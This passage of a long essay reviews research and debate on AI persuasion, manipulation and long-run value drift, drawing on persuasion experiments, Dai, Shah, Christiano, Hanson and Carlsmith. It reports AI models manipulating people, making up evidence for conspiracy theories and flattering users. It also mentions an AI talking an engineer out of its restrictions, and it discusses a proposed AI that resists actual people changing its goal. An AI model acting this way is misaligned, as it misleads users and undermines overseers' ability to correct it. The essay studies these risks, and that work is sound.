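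This made the models less accurate. Across the whole study, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent were accurate when it was told to use information and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors may occur because the models make so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become detectably more persuasive.

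These comparisons don't show whether AI is better at this than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI's human opponents included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's views on British policies, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

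| Persuader | Average movement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved by too little to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in these groups, excluding the canvassers, had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

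The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its messages to about the length and speed of the debaters' own. Before coaching, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from volume, which is a more ordinary method than the search for flaws in someone's values that Dai describes. But participants found volume hard to resist. Whether a persuader's claims were false had almost no relation to whether people thought it had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

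In the last experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. On average, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, 2,782 participants gave their views again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers found no evidence that people who had talked to the AI gave more from a new bonus than other participants did. They had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

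### Opinions and deeper values

These experiments are probably better evidence about beliefs than about values, since the models persuaded people mainly with apparent facts. A person can change their mind about rent control after hearing new facts about rents and still care about the same things. The donations are no better as evidence of changed values. Most people already think helping children is good, so the AI may only have reminded them of this or convinced them that a few pence would help.

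Dai worries that Bob will stop caring about the wood, and neither study tested anything like that. Participants had short conversations with a stranger about issues they hadn't chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or add to them, which matters a great deal for people who talk to an AI every day.

This fading makes a steady loss of influence to persuasive rivals less worrying. If most converts drift back within a year, rivals have to keep persuading them. But a temporary change of opinion can have permanent results, even if the person's values come back afterwards. Alice needs Bob to agree with her only on the day he signs the contract. Likewise, a campaign needs to persuade someone only until they vote, and an AI needs to persuade an engineer only until the engineer removes one of its restrictions.

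The experiments also don't test Dai's claim that attack is easier than defence. They show that AI can out-argue people over text, but no participant had an AI of their own to help them.

### Truth, rivals and limited attention

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to theories about events that are still developing. If true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, widespread AI persuasion might leave people better informed overall.

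Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned them an AI that argued for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, repeating the earlier success, but arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. Ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively.

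On average, truth had no clear advantage. People who heard the case for the theory also thought that the AI's arguments were better and contained more new information. But some results suggested that truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, the AI that argued against the theory moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent for the AI that argued for it. In a later experiment, people wrote mock social media posts. Hearing the case against a theory improved their posts a lot, while hearing the case for it made little difference.

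The damage was also easy to repair. One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. After talking to an AI that made up evidence for this, they were 99 per cent sure. A second AI then corrected the false claims, and their certainty fell to 10 per cent. On average, the corrections in the first experiment left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. This is encouraging, but the participants knew by then that the first AI had misled them, and the second AI knew which claims to correct. Bob has nobody to tell him that Alice's AI has been manipulating him, and most of what it told him was true.

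Rival persuaders might cancel each other out, which Jones and Bergen mention as one reason why AI might not change much. The similar effects of arguing for and against a theory make this plausible for a question with two sides. It is less reassuring for Bob. The wildlife charity could get its own AI to write to him, but the charity wants the wood just as Alice does. Two equally strong persuaders might leave him undecided without helping him work out what he cares about. One may also be stronger than the other. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever supplies the best models could choose which positions those models argue for.

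Attention may be a firmer limit. The policy conversations in the contest with the debaters typically lasted 14 minutes, and people seldom give a political campaign that much time unless someone pays them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that online platforms can control who gets access to their users, and that a stranger may persuade people less easily than someone they know and trust. People might also learn to dismiss arguments from AI, although studies haven't found that telling people an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive.

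These limits protect people from strangers' AI better than from AI they already use. The man with the story game gave his AI hours of attention every evening. A company that wanted to change its users' values would already have their attention and trust.

### Defences

Bob's assistant could start by checking facts, which gives a developer something definite to train on. In the 2025 persuasion study, an AI's accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), so an assistant could catch many false claims about the charity. It could also look for what Alice's AI left out, such as the charity's successes, and remind Bob what Alice stands to gain. But it would still have to decide which omissions matter, and fact-checking can't settle whether his daughter's debts should count for more than the birds.

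An assistant could also shorten a long message to its main claims and wait a day before passing it on. This might help, because the AI in the contest with the debaters lost about 4 points of its effect when it had to write short, slow messages, but nobody has tested it as a defence. The slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. Slowing every message would also make it harder for Bob to learn things he would be glad to know.

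This assumes that the assistant acts in Bob's interest. A sycophantic assistant might praise whatever decision he was leaning towards. And if Alice could influence the company that makes the assistant, she could use it to manipulate Bob more effectively than she could with a letter.

Companies can also restrict the AI that does the persuading. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, about a third of the increase without that instruction, while its ability to lower belief hardly changed. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, refused almost entirely to promote the theories. Such safeguards favour truth without anyone having to define manipulation. But someone who wants to mislead people won't add them, and the experiment with the small Llama model shows that a manipulator doesn't need a commercial system.

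The law can reach some manipulators who ignore voluntary safeguards. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that harmfully exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

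Bob would probably struggle to win a case. Alice's AI told him few lies, and under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation. The preamble also describes harm mainly in terms of health and money. If Alice paid a fair price, Bob would have to argue that losing his attachment to the wood was a significant harm, and he may no longer believe that. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it may not cover some of the systems most capable of manipulation.

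The ban has applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, breaking it can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Authorities and courts have therefore had little time to settle what "appreciably" and "significant" mean. Proof will also be difficult, because nobody can observe what Bob would have decided if Alice's AI had never written to him. If a product has many users, a regulator could get round this by running an experiment like those on persuasion, in which only some people are randomly assigned to use the product. The same easy measurements that help a manipulator train an AI would help the regulator show how the product affects people's decisions on average, but the regulator would still have to show that the effect was harmful.

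## Whether an aligned AI would protect human judgement by itself

Suppose Bob has his own assistant that tries to do what he wants. He doesn't want anyone to talk him out of what he cares about, so the assistant has a reason to protect his judgement even without a special rule. If this reason is usually strong enough, and the assistant is usually capable enough to act on it, the third premise of Dai's argument is false. Intent alignment would then prevent most of the harm Dai describes.

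### Why helpfulness might be enough

A helpful AI could have changed how some of the earlier stories ended. The owner of the haulage firm, for example, thought of herself as fair. An AI that understood this would have told her, long before she owned most of the town's rented houses, that she had stopped meeting her tenants. It might have suggested letting them elect someone who could overrule her on rents. She could have refused, but someone who cares about fairness would probably have listened.

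Shah thought a capable AI could learn a lot of this from history. It would find that power corrupts and that people don't like having their weaknesses exploited, so it should at least hesitate before doing anything that might corrupt people or exploit them. He compared it to an employee who knows which decisions to take alone and which to bring to a manager. The people in charge could answer its questions cautiously and only gradually let it do more, which would give them time to work out what they want. But he thought narrow AI systems had essentially no hope of noticing such problems, so in the short term the people who deploy them would have to be careful instead.

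Christiano argued that an aligned AI could also protect people from other people's AIs. If Alice's AI can predict that a message will make Bob sell the wood for a reason he wouldn't endorse, then an equally capable AI working for Bob can make the same prediction and warn him. In the simplest case, Alice's AI writes thousands of messages and picks the one most likely to persuade him, and Bob's AI repeats the calculation before Bob reads the message.

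This partly answers Dai's worry that a defender has nothing definite to train on. Bob's AI can predict that he will sell, but it still has to work out whether his reason is a bad one, and Christiano accepted that this is less clear when nobody can tell manipulation from honest deliberation. He suggested comparing the conclusion a message leads someone to with the one they would have reached by thinking alone. That comparison would flag a good argument from a friend as well as Alice's letters.

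The best argument that alignment is enough is that aligned AI could help solve human safety problems later. Christiano expected that AI systems would eventually do far more work than people on how values go wrong and how to prevent it. If so, people don't need to solve these problems before building powerful AI, as long as the AI wants to help and has enough time to do so. Shah similarly hoped that people who no longer had to worry about food, shelter and disease could deliberate for a long time and make progress, with AI suggesting arguments they hadn't considered.

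### Damage in the meantime

Christiano didn't think this made present work pointless, because "a lot of damage could be done" before AI systems are good enough to take over that work. People will design the AIs of that period, and some of those AIs may be much better at manipulating users than at helping them work out what they want.

He listed several things that could help. Researchers could study how people deliberate well and which pressures corrupt their values, and both people and AIs could use the results. Developers could make AI better at helping people clarify what they really want. Companies could change the default settings of potentially manipulative products. The man's story game, for example, might end after an hour unless he had decided otherwise that morning. Christiano thought defaults could matter a great deal for people who have no strong views about how their preferences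 change, or who can't see how today's choices will affect them. Finally, very wise people could gain more influence, for example by acquiring resources or earning others' trust.

These suggestions require more than an AI that tries to help its user. A company has to choose the defaults, and somebody has to fund the research. So the list counts against the simplest version of the argument that alignment is enough, though Christiano never made that version. His last suggestion is also harder to carry out than it looks, because people who compete for moral standing will try to seem wise.

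Shah once hoped to deal with human safety problems by training the people who supervise AI not to have them. Christiano replied that supervisors and users play different roles in the training scheme he works on. Supervisors teach the AI to reason helpfully, and the finished AI then tries to get users what they really want. A company can select its supervisors and train them to be careful, but it can't replace its users with more careful people, because the AI exists to serve the users it has.

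### Whether AI can help with philosophy

Wei Dai (2019) doubted that an aligned AI could give people the help they need. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he claimed that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and he could think of only five ways for this to go well.

1. People answer the important questions beforehand and program the answers into the AI.
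2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. The AI learns to do philosophy from people or from simulations of them.
4. The world stops technological progress before anyone settles space, and spends thousands or millions of years thinking.
5. AIs are corrigible to their users, enough users care about philosophy, and the AIs keep those users safe until they find the answers.

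The hope that intent alignment is enough is roughly the fifth. Dai wrote about human safety problems partly to show how hard it would be to keep users "safe" for that long.

One obstacle is that developers may not know how to train an AI to do philosophy well. In the discussion below *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai argued that testing what engineers build stops technology from going too far off course, even when experiments are rare, so developers can rely more heavily on machine learning in that area. Philosophy has no comparable test, so an AI trained on people's opinions of philosophical arguments might only learn which arguments people like.

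Shah replied that philosophers have written a great deal, much of it freely available, while technology often requires slow experiments that yield little data. He expected AI to have roughly the same mix of abilities as people. If anything, he thought AI might improve more at philosophy, because people are only just capable of it, which leaves more room for improvement. He described these intuitions as extremely fragile and probably wrong.

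Dai also drew a comparison with the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems from computer science. Problems near the bottom involve determining whether a solution exists, such as a way to complete a large sudoku, and a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Problems higher up have more layers, like determining whether a player has a move that leaves a winning response to every reply. Each added layer makes an answer harder to check. Dai feared that several approaches to alignment would mostly speed up work that resembles the problems near the bottom, while philosophical progress might resemble problems much higher up or fall outside the hierarchy.

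Philosophical debates have many layers, because people raise objections to every argument and reply to every objection. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who now works on AI safety, thinks AI could help people work through these layers. He expects developers to build assistants that have no philosophical views of their own to impose. Such an assistant could list every position on a question, the most serious objections to each, the replies, and the objections to those replies. Human philosophers can spend their whole careers working out one small part of such a list, and their successors can't be sure that even that part is free of mistakes.

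Dai answered that the map grows exponentially. If every claim had three serious objections and every objection had three replies, the tenth layer alone would contain 59,049 entries. Somebody has to decide which branches deserve attention, and AI may not judge that well. Even philosophers who have read the same literature often reach different conclusions. People with too much to read will be tempted to ask the AI what to conclude, as many Claude users already do about their relationships.

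Thornley agreed that the questions are important but thought people had little chance of settling them before powerful AI arrives. Parfit spent decades trying to settle ethics in *On What Matters*, but few of his colleagues found it convincing. Thornley blamed differences in basic intuitions. In some fields, such as population ethics (how many people should exist and how well off they should be), philosophers have proved that every view has some unwelcome implication. This is a good reason not to wait for philosophers, but it also makes the AI assistant less promising, because even a complete list of arguments won't settle a disagreement that comes from intuitions.

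Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer, is more optimistic and thinks it reasonably likely that AI can do good philosophy even though people generally can't verify the answers (*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought). A Forethought podcast discussed how people could tell whether an AI was better at philosophy than they are, and the danger that they will select against moral reasoning that seems weird to them and so get stuck with mediocre reasoning. For example, if someone in 1700 had trained an AI on the approval of educated Europeans, it would probably have learned not to argue for votes for women.

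How much this matters depends on how much philosophy people need. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post suggested that a pretty good future might require far less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai accepted that people might be that lucky, but didn't think anyone should rely on it. Bob's assistant can tell him that Alice gains from the sale, or that he could wait a month before signing, without a theory of ethics. It needs much more philosophy to answer whether Bob cares less about the birds because he has grown wiser or because someone has worn him down.

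### Deferring to judgement that is failing

Even an AI that is good at philosophy might leave the final decision to someone whose judgement is getting worse. Christiano had argued that a corrigible AI would learn to understand its overseer better, because the overseer would want it to. Dai pointed out in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) that we can think of the overseer and the AI together as a single agent, whose preferences may be a distorted version of what the overseer would truly value.

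The overseer may put too much weight on a contemporary ideology. They may prefer advisers who agree with them, or admire people for being certain about morality. They may also make an innocent mistake about something new, such as which AI-created experiences are safe or which changes to make to their own minds. A corrigible AI corrects its own errors about the overseer, but that leads to good values only if the overseer's errors tend to get corrected too.

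If they do tend to get corrected, the same tendency should help other kinds of AI, including one that tries to learn people's values and then acts on them directly. Dai concluded that he and others whom Christiano had persuaded should perhaps pay more attention to the alternatives.

One commenter guessed that people would correct their own values if they were careful in the right way. The commenter's reasoning was that it is harder to be wrong about broad principles of good thinking than about particular moral questions, and that someone with good enough principles will eventually notice other mistakes. Dai asked how likely people were to be that careful when, by his generous estimate, the equivalent of three people worked full time on the relevant questions. Another commenter defended corrigibility because it leaves people free to change their minds, whereas an AI that acts on what it has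 learned might make its best guess permanent. Dai thought developers might at least be able to examine what such an AI had learned and notice that it was unsafe.

Shah's cautious AI would ask its overseer before doing anything important, but asking can itself do harm. Suppose the AI asks the haulage owner whether she would like to buy the town's newspaper, which prints her tenants' complaints. She might never have thought of buying it otherwise. Since Dai trusted people's judgement only within a narrow range, he thought a powerful AI would have to break a big decision into smaller questions that its overseer could safely handle, then infer what the overseer would say about the whole decision.

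Shah suggested that the AI could hold back its most dangerous questions until it and the overseer had worked out what makes a question dangerous. He also noted that such questions would presumably do the same harm if the overseer thought of them without help. The plan is sensible if the overseer has time to wait, but Dai worried that cautious AIs would lose out to less cautious ones. The haulage owner's competitors, for example, might buy the newspaper first.

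Shah also doubted that a technical solution could protect people who didn't want protection. A well-motivated AI should provide any safeguard its operator would want on reflection anyway, and the operator has no reason to use an AI with safeguards that go against those wishes. He therefore thought the problem was mainly to get people, especially those who operate AI, to agree to be careful.

Dai answered with examples of AIs that many people would choose but nobody yet knows how to build. One could tell people whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, and how to enjoy its benefits without that happening. Another could tell them whether a message was a good moral argument or just very persuasive manipulation. Shah thought that a well-motivated AI could work on these problems as well as people can now. Even if he is right, people may need the answers before the AI finds them.

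### When technology outruns wisdom

Dai imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an aligned AI that is extremely good at developing such weapons but only a little better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had the weapons. But if several countries have access to the AI, they will probably develop the weapons sooner, even though each country's AI does exactly what its users ask.

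The same thing could happen with technologies that affect people's judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazardous new technology arrives every 20 years, and that society deals with one at a time and takes 15 years to learn to handle each. It then has five years to spare before the next one.

| | New technologies a year | Technologies society can learn to handle a year | What happens |
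|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.05 | 0.07 | Society keeps up. |
| AI makes technologies arrive 10 times as fast and doubles the speed of learning | 0.5 | 0.13 | Society falls behind. |
| AI makes both 10 times as fast | 0.5 | 0.67 | Society keeps up. |

In the second case, 15 technologies arrive in 30 years and society learns to handle only four of them, even though it learns twice as fast as before. In the third case, a technology arrives every two years and society needs a year and a half to learn to handle each one.

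If AI multiplies the rate at which hazards arrive by *a* and the speed of learning by *l*, society keeps up as long as *a*/20 is no greater than *l*/15, which means *a*/*l* can be at most 4/3. In this example, however fast both become, society starts to fall behind only when *a* is more than a third larger than *l*.

Real learning may not speed up so neatly. It takes about 20 years to find out how children who grow up with AI companions turn out as adults, however clever the researchers are. Suppose five of the 15 years are spent waiting for such results. Even if AI made the rest of the learning instant, society would learn only three times as fast, and it would fall behind if technologies arrived more than four times as fast. Studying several technologies at once would help, but society would do worse if the technologies it hadn't yet learned to handle made people think less clearly about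 the next one, as Dai fears.

Dai expected technology to speed up more than wisdom because developers have a better way to train AI for technical work and customers pay more for it. One commentator on his argument described a possible result as the science and technology of 1960 with the philosophy of 1460. In an interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of the leading AIs must lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

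Shah probably once agreed that AI would widen the gap, but he became unsure. He said that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had damaged people's values. He admitted that this wasn't a very good argument, because if our ancestors' values had been corrupted, we wouldn't see the change as corruption.

He also pointed out that these problems come from progress in general, so a technology that made people smarter would cause them too. Dai replied that smarter people would probably make all kinds of intellectual progress faster and at about the same rate, as in the last row of the table, whereas AI may not. Nobody has measured either rate, so the model can only identify what the two sides would need to find out.

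### AI that answers to idealised people

Dai proposed a design for an AI that would ultimately answer to idealised humans, such as detailed computer emulations of people's brains, rather than depend on the people around it. These idealised humans would live in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, with other emulated people for company. Nobody outside could manipulate them, and they would encounter new technologies and ideas only when they were ready.

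The AI's final goal would be to do whatever these simulated people would settle on after long reflection. Running the simulation would take far too much computing power, so the designers would give the AI a hint that, for now, it could serve this goal by learning from actual people. Once it was powerful enough, it could stop depending on them and work out the answer more directly. If actual people had become corrupted in the meantime, that needn't affect the result.

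Shah first thought the AI would set aside actual people's views only when those views began to contradict one another a lot. Dai thought this would be too late, since everyone might be corrupted in the same direction. He wanted the AI to start estimating the idealised people's views as soon as it could. He also wanted it to resist any attempt by actual people to change its final goal, in case they had already been corrupted in a way it couldn't detect.

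Shah often trusted people who were in a situation more than people who thought about it from somewhere safe. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who said that waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. An emulated person who had never left a comfortable virtual village might misjudge many things in the same way.

Christiano replied that the idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. The point of the design is to let them have it when they are ready. Shah accepted this and withdrew the objection. He kept a smaller one, that an emulated person might, for their own sake, refuse to be waterboarded even if it would help them decide what is best for everyone else.

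Christiano mentioned that emulated people might realise they were probably in a simulation and behave differently, or might favour themselves over the actual people they were supposed to represent. Another commenter pointed out that the emulations might only be rough predictions of real people, and would have the same weaknesses if anyone took them out of their safe environment.

Dai thought that corrigibility was in some ways "opposed to safety", because an AI that accepts correction from actual people can be led astray by them. Christiano saw no real conflict. He said that an AI can be corrigible to anyone, and that Dai's worries only suggest that actual people may be the wrong people for it to be corrigible to. Dai replied that even idealised people wouldn't be perfectly safe, so some tension between corrigibility and safety would remain.

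Aligning an AI with idealised people could also make its mistakes harder to correct. Developers want corrigible AI because they expect to make mistakes when they build it. If they get the idealised people slightly wrong, actual people will object to what the AI does, and the AI may take their objections as a sign that they have been corrupted. Those people couldn't easily tell whether the AI was protecting them from their own errors or making one itself. Dai also suggested that a powerful AI might reverse people's corruption through superhuman persuasion. If Bob's AI did this to restore his love of the wood, its method could look very much like Alice's.

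### Giving power to AI that is safer than people

Dai's more radical suggestion was to use AI to transfer power from people, who are probably unsafe, to AIs designed from the start to be safe. Such an AI might not crave status or be swayed by flattery. People could also test it in ways that no politician would agree to.

Shah found it hard to see how anyone could build a safe AI without relying on people to decide what counts as good behaviour. People have thought about that for thousands of years and still don't agree. Dai answered that this was a tiny amount of thinking compared with what computers could eventually do. He wanted designers to work out what it means to do philosophy well, so that the AI could discover for itself what is good instead of having their answer programmed in. But this plan depends on the same philosophical competence he doubted AI would acquire by default, and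 a mistake could be very hard to reverse once the AI had power.

In another discussion, one commenter preferred a moral AI to powerful people with obedient AIs, because power corrupts people and a moral AI would try to protect them from that corruption. Someone replied that some groups of people have demonstrably made philosophical progress, whereas making an AI philosophically competent looks hard. That seems a good reason not to give AI general authority yet. It doesn't rule out smaller steps that people can reverse, such as letting an AI delay a decision for a week but not make it.

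### What developers tell their models to do

Today's commercial assistants follow their company's rules as well as their users' requests, so those rules help determine how far an assistant protects its users' judgement. Christiano pictured an AI's overseer as someone like a Google engineer and its user as someone like a visitor to Google's website. Dai noted that such an AI wouldn't let the visitor modify it or shut it down, and wouldn't explain how to hack into a bank. He thought "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" would describe it better than "corrigible".

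Shah hoped that most power would stay with careful overseers, so that users could hurt themselves but not do much harm to others. Dai objected that this would give the overseers, or their companies, tremendous power, which might corrupt them too. The experiments on cheating suggest another worry, that the job of overseer would attract dominant people.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on manipulation. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Claude may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, Anthropic says, something has probably gone wrong. Under these rules, the smoker's chatbot could tell the story of the father who died, but the chatbot that pretended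 to be a grieving immigrant would be in violation.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Since February 2025, it has prohibited them from pursuing an agenda of their own by steering users. OpenAI lists psychological manipulation, leaving out relevant facts and emphasising some viewpoints over others as possible forms of steering. In October 2025, it added guidance that the models should support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

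On independent thinking, OpenAI puts more emphasis on the user's right to make their own decisions and on keeping the model's agenda out of them. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider whether a person would endorse their reliance on it if they thought about it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and then it is fine for Claude to just write it. Anthropic's approach is closer to ambitious alignment, and it would give Claude a reason to question the person who wants an AI to write every romantic message. But Claude would have to guess what that person would endorse, often from a single conversation.

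A written rule is only useful if the model follows it. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update even though its rules already discouraged sycophancy. A clear prohibition may be easier to enforce, which would fit GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories. Anthropic's preference model did little to favour answers that left the judgement to the user, which is less encouraging for independent thinking. Sharma and colleagues found a rise in potential distortion, but this doesn't show whether Claude follows Anthropic's constitution, because the user ratings they studied end in late 2025, before the constitution was released.

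## Value drift, lock-in and the limits of control over future values

Bob's grandchildren might not care about his wood even if nobody had ever manipulated him. They might grow up in a city, find birdsong dull and wonder why anyone would keep land for animals when people need homes. Their values would differ from his just because they had grown up in a different world, without anyone setting out to change them.

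The last of the four premises was that the damage may not correct itself. Ordinary change between generations could count for or against this premise. The descendants of people with aligned AI and no enemies might still build a world their ancestors would have hated. But societies have also lost bad values this way, since the people who hold them die and their children may think differently. AI could make values change faster, or let someone stop them from changing.

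### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson has argued in a series of recorded conversations that much of the fear of AI is really fear of change. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased several of these conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*.

Hanson thinks people's values have changed enormously over history, on subjects from family and work to religion. If people from the ancient world could see the present, many would object that their descendants have abandoned their gods, answer back to their elders, put romance before duty to family and destroy nature on a large scale.

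Hanson thinks argument had little to do with this. Cultures tried different practices, and those that helped a culture last, grow or attract imitators became more common. When people took up farming, for example, they came to hold values that suited it. As people have grown richer over the past few centuries, the old pressures have eased and they have partly returned to foragers' habits. In his view, they still accept hierarchy and obedience at work, but outside work they are more promiscuous, more democratic and fonder of travel.

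Hanson expects values to keep changing with or without AI, because human nature allows a very wide range of values and he sees no obvious limit to it. AI would mainly speed up the change. By his figures, the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, compared with every 1,000 years a few centuries ago. Ten doublings would take 150 years at today's pace, but only ten years if AI made the economy double every year. If values changed in step with the economy, which nobody has shown, people could see as much change in a decade as their families would otherwise see in five or six generations.

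If Hanson is right, solving alignment won't stop values from drifting between generations. An aligned AI does what its user wants, but it cannot make the user's great-grandchildren want the same things unless someone uses it to control them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested to Hanson that, on Hanson's view, alignment is easy in the short run and impossible in the long run, and Hanson agreed.

Mowshowitz was less persuaded by the history. He thought that most ancient people, once they got over the shock, would come to approve of most present-day values, including the rejection of slavery. He said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy full of people who had the values of China in 2000 BC. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that people's deeper values, such as enjoying their lives, have stayed much the same while the means of satisfying them have changed.

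Hanson replied to Grace that nobody knows which values are deep. Someone might not mind losing a favourite song as long as people still liked hip hop. They might accept losing hip hop if people still liked music, and even losing music if people enjoyed something equally difficult and expressive. Hanson could find no principle for deciding where to stop.

None of them had data on this. Values have clearly changed a great deal, but Hanson's claim that argument played a small part is much less certain. Campaigners argued against slavery for decades while economies were also changing, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to abolition. The answer matters because people have more reason to trust changes that came from better arguments.

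### The price of holding values still

Hanson doesn't conclude that people should stop the drift. He thinks holding values still would require some form of global government, because a country that forbids change will tend to lose out to countries that allow it. People have little experience with global government, and he fears that one would give up growth for safety, much as he thinks people gave up most of the benefits of nuclear energy. It would also have to keep everyone in the solar system, because settlers around other stars would be out of its reach. He would rather have very strange descendants spread across the galaxies than familiar ones who slowly decay at home.

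Someone who doesn't care about galaxies can still share part of this worry, because a government strong enough to keep Bob's grandchildren interested in birds could also prevent them from doing almost anything else.

In a 2024 talk, Hanson described a different danger, which he calls cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines his reasoning. He thinks competition between species does more to keep life well adapted than competition within a species, and that the same is true of cultures. But there are far fewer separate cultures than there were a couple of hundred years ago, and less war and famine to weed out the ones with harmful habits. Habits can therefore spread without anyone finding out whether a society can survive with them. If people everywhere came to prefer careers and travel to having children, for example, there would be no society with other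 habits left to take over.

His remedy is hard to reconcile with his fear of central control. In *the end of culture*, he rejects splitting the world into isolated groups and proposes steering culture deliberately. People would have to learn to manage cultures, perhaps starting with those of companies. They would also need more competent governments and have to care more about whether their group survives in the long run. He admits that none of this is easy.

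Hanson is a little more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*. Most people object to letting capitalism control much more of human life, but they seem to mind less if it controls the lives of AIs, and competition among AIs might be fierce enough to end cultural drift. People could prevent this by loving AIs so much that they shelter them from competition, or by fearing AIs so much that they pass laws forcing AIs to follow human culture, which is how Hanson describes alignment. On this view, alignment doesn't end cultural drift and may even stop competition among AIs from ending it.

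One reader asked why anybody would want AI cultures that are better adapted, when the obvious adaptation would be to do without people. The objection seems right, because a culture is adapted if it lasts and spreads, and a civilisation could do both after losing everything its founders cared about. Hanson's remedy might save complex life from dying out, but it wouldn't protect anyone's values.

### Whether any successor will do

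In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) accused people who worry about AI of treating AIs as outsiders, out of prejudice and fear of change. They accept that their grandchildren will have different values, so he thinks they should be more relaxed about AIs, which he expects to start out much like their makers.

Carlsmith replied in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that companies will train AIs to fit into a human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have values like ours. He also doubts that laws will keep protecting people once AIs hold most of the hard power. But he takes the point about drift seriously and asks what would follow if it were true.

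Suppose that without AI, people's values would drift until their descendants made a world we would find worthless even if we fully understood it. Carlsmith says this would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to exert more control over it. It would give them no reason to accept whoever comes next. Hanson's argument shows that AIs and future people may pose the same problem, but it doesn't show that there is no problem.

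Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the ancient Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't force their values on us. If Aristotle would have given up his defence of slavery after hearing the arguments against it, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. A common response is that we should be glad the Greeks didn't force their values on us, but Carlsmith thinks our gladness is a bad test, because almost anyone who comes into existence is glad that nobody arranged for someone else to exist instead. If people carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad too.

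Hanson can't easily use this answer, since he denies that reason had much to do with the changes. If the Greeks would be horrified by us even after careful thought, their example suggests that we would be horrified by our descendants, but it doesn't explain why we should let that happen.

Carlsmith thinks people should leave room for changes they would endorse on reflection, rather than fix their present opinions forever. He also distinguishes influencing which people come to exist from brainwashing them. Even so, he feels uneasy about trying to control the values of future people, and he thinks alignment researchers should too.

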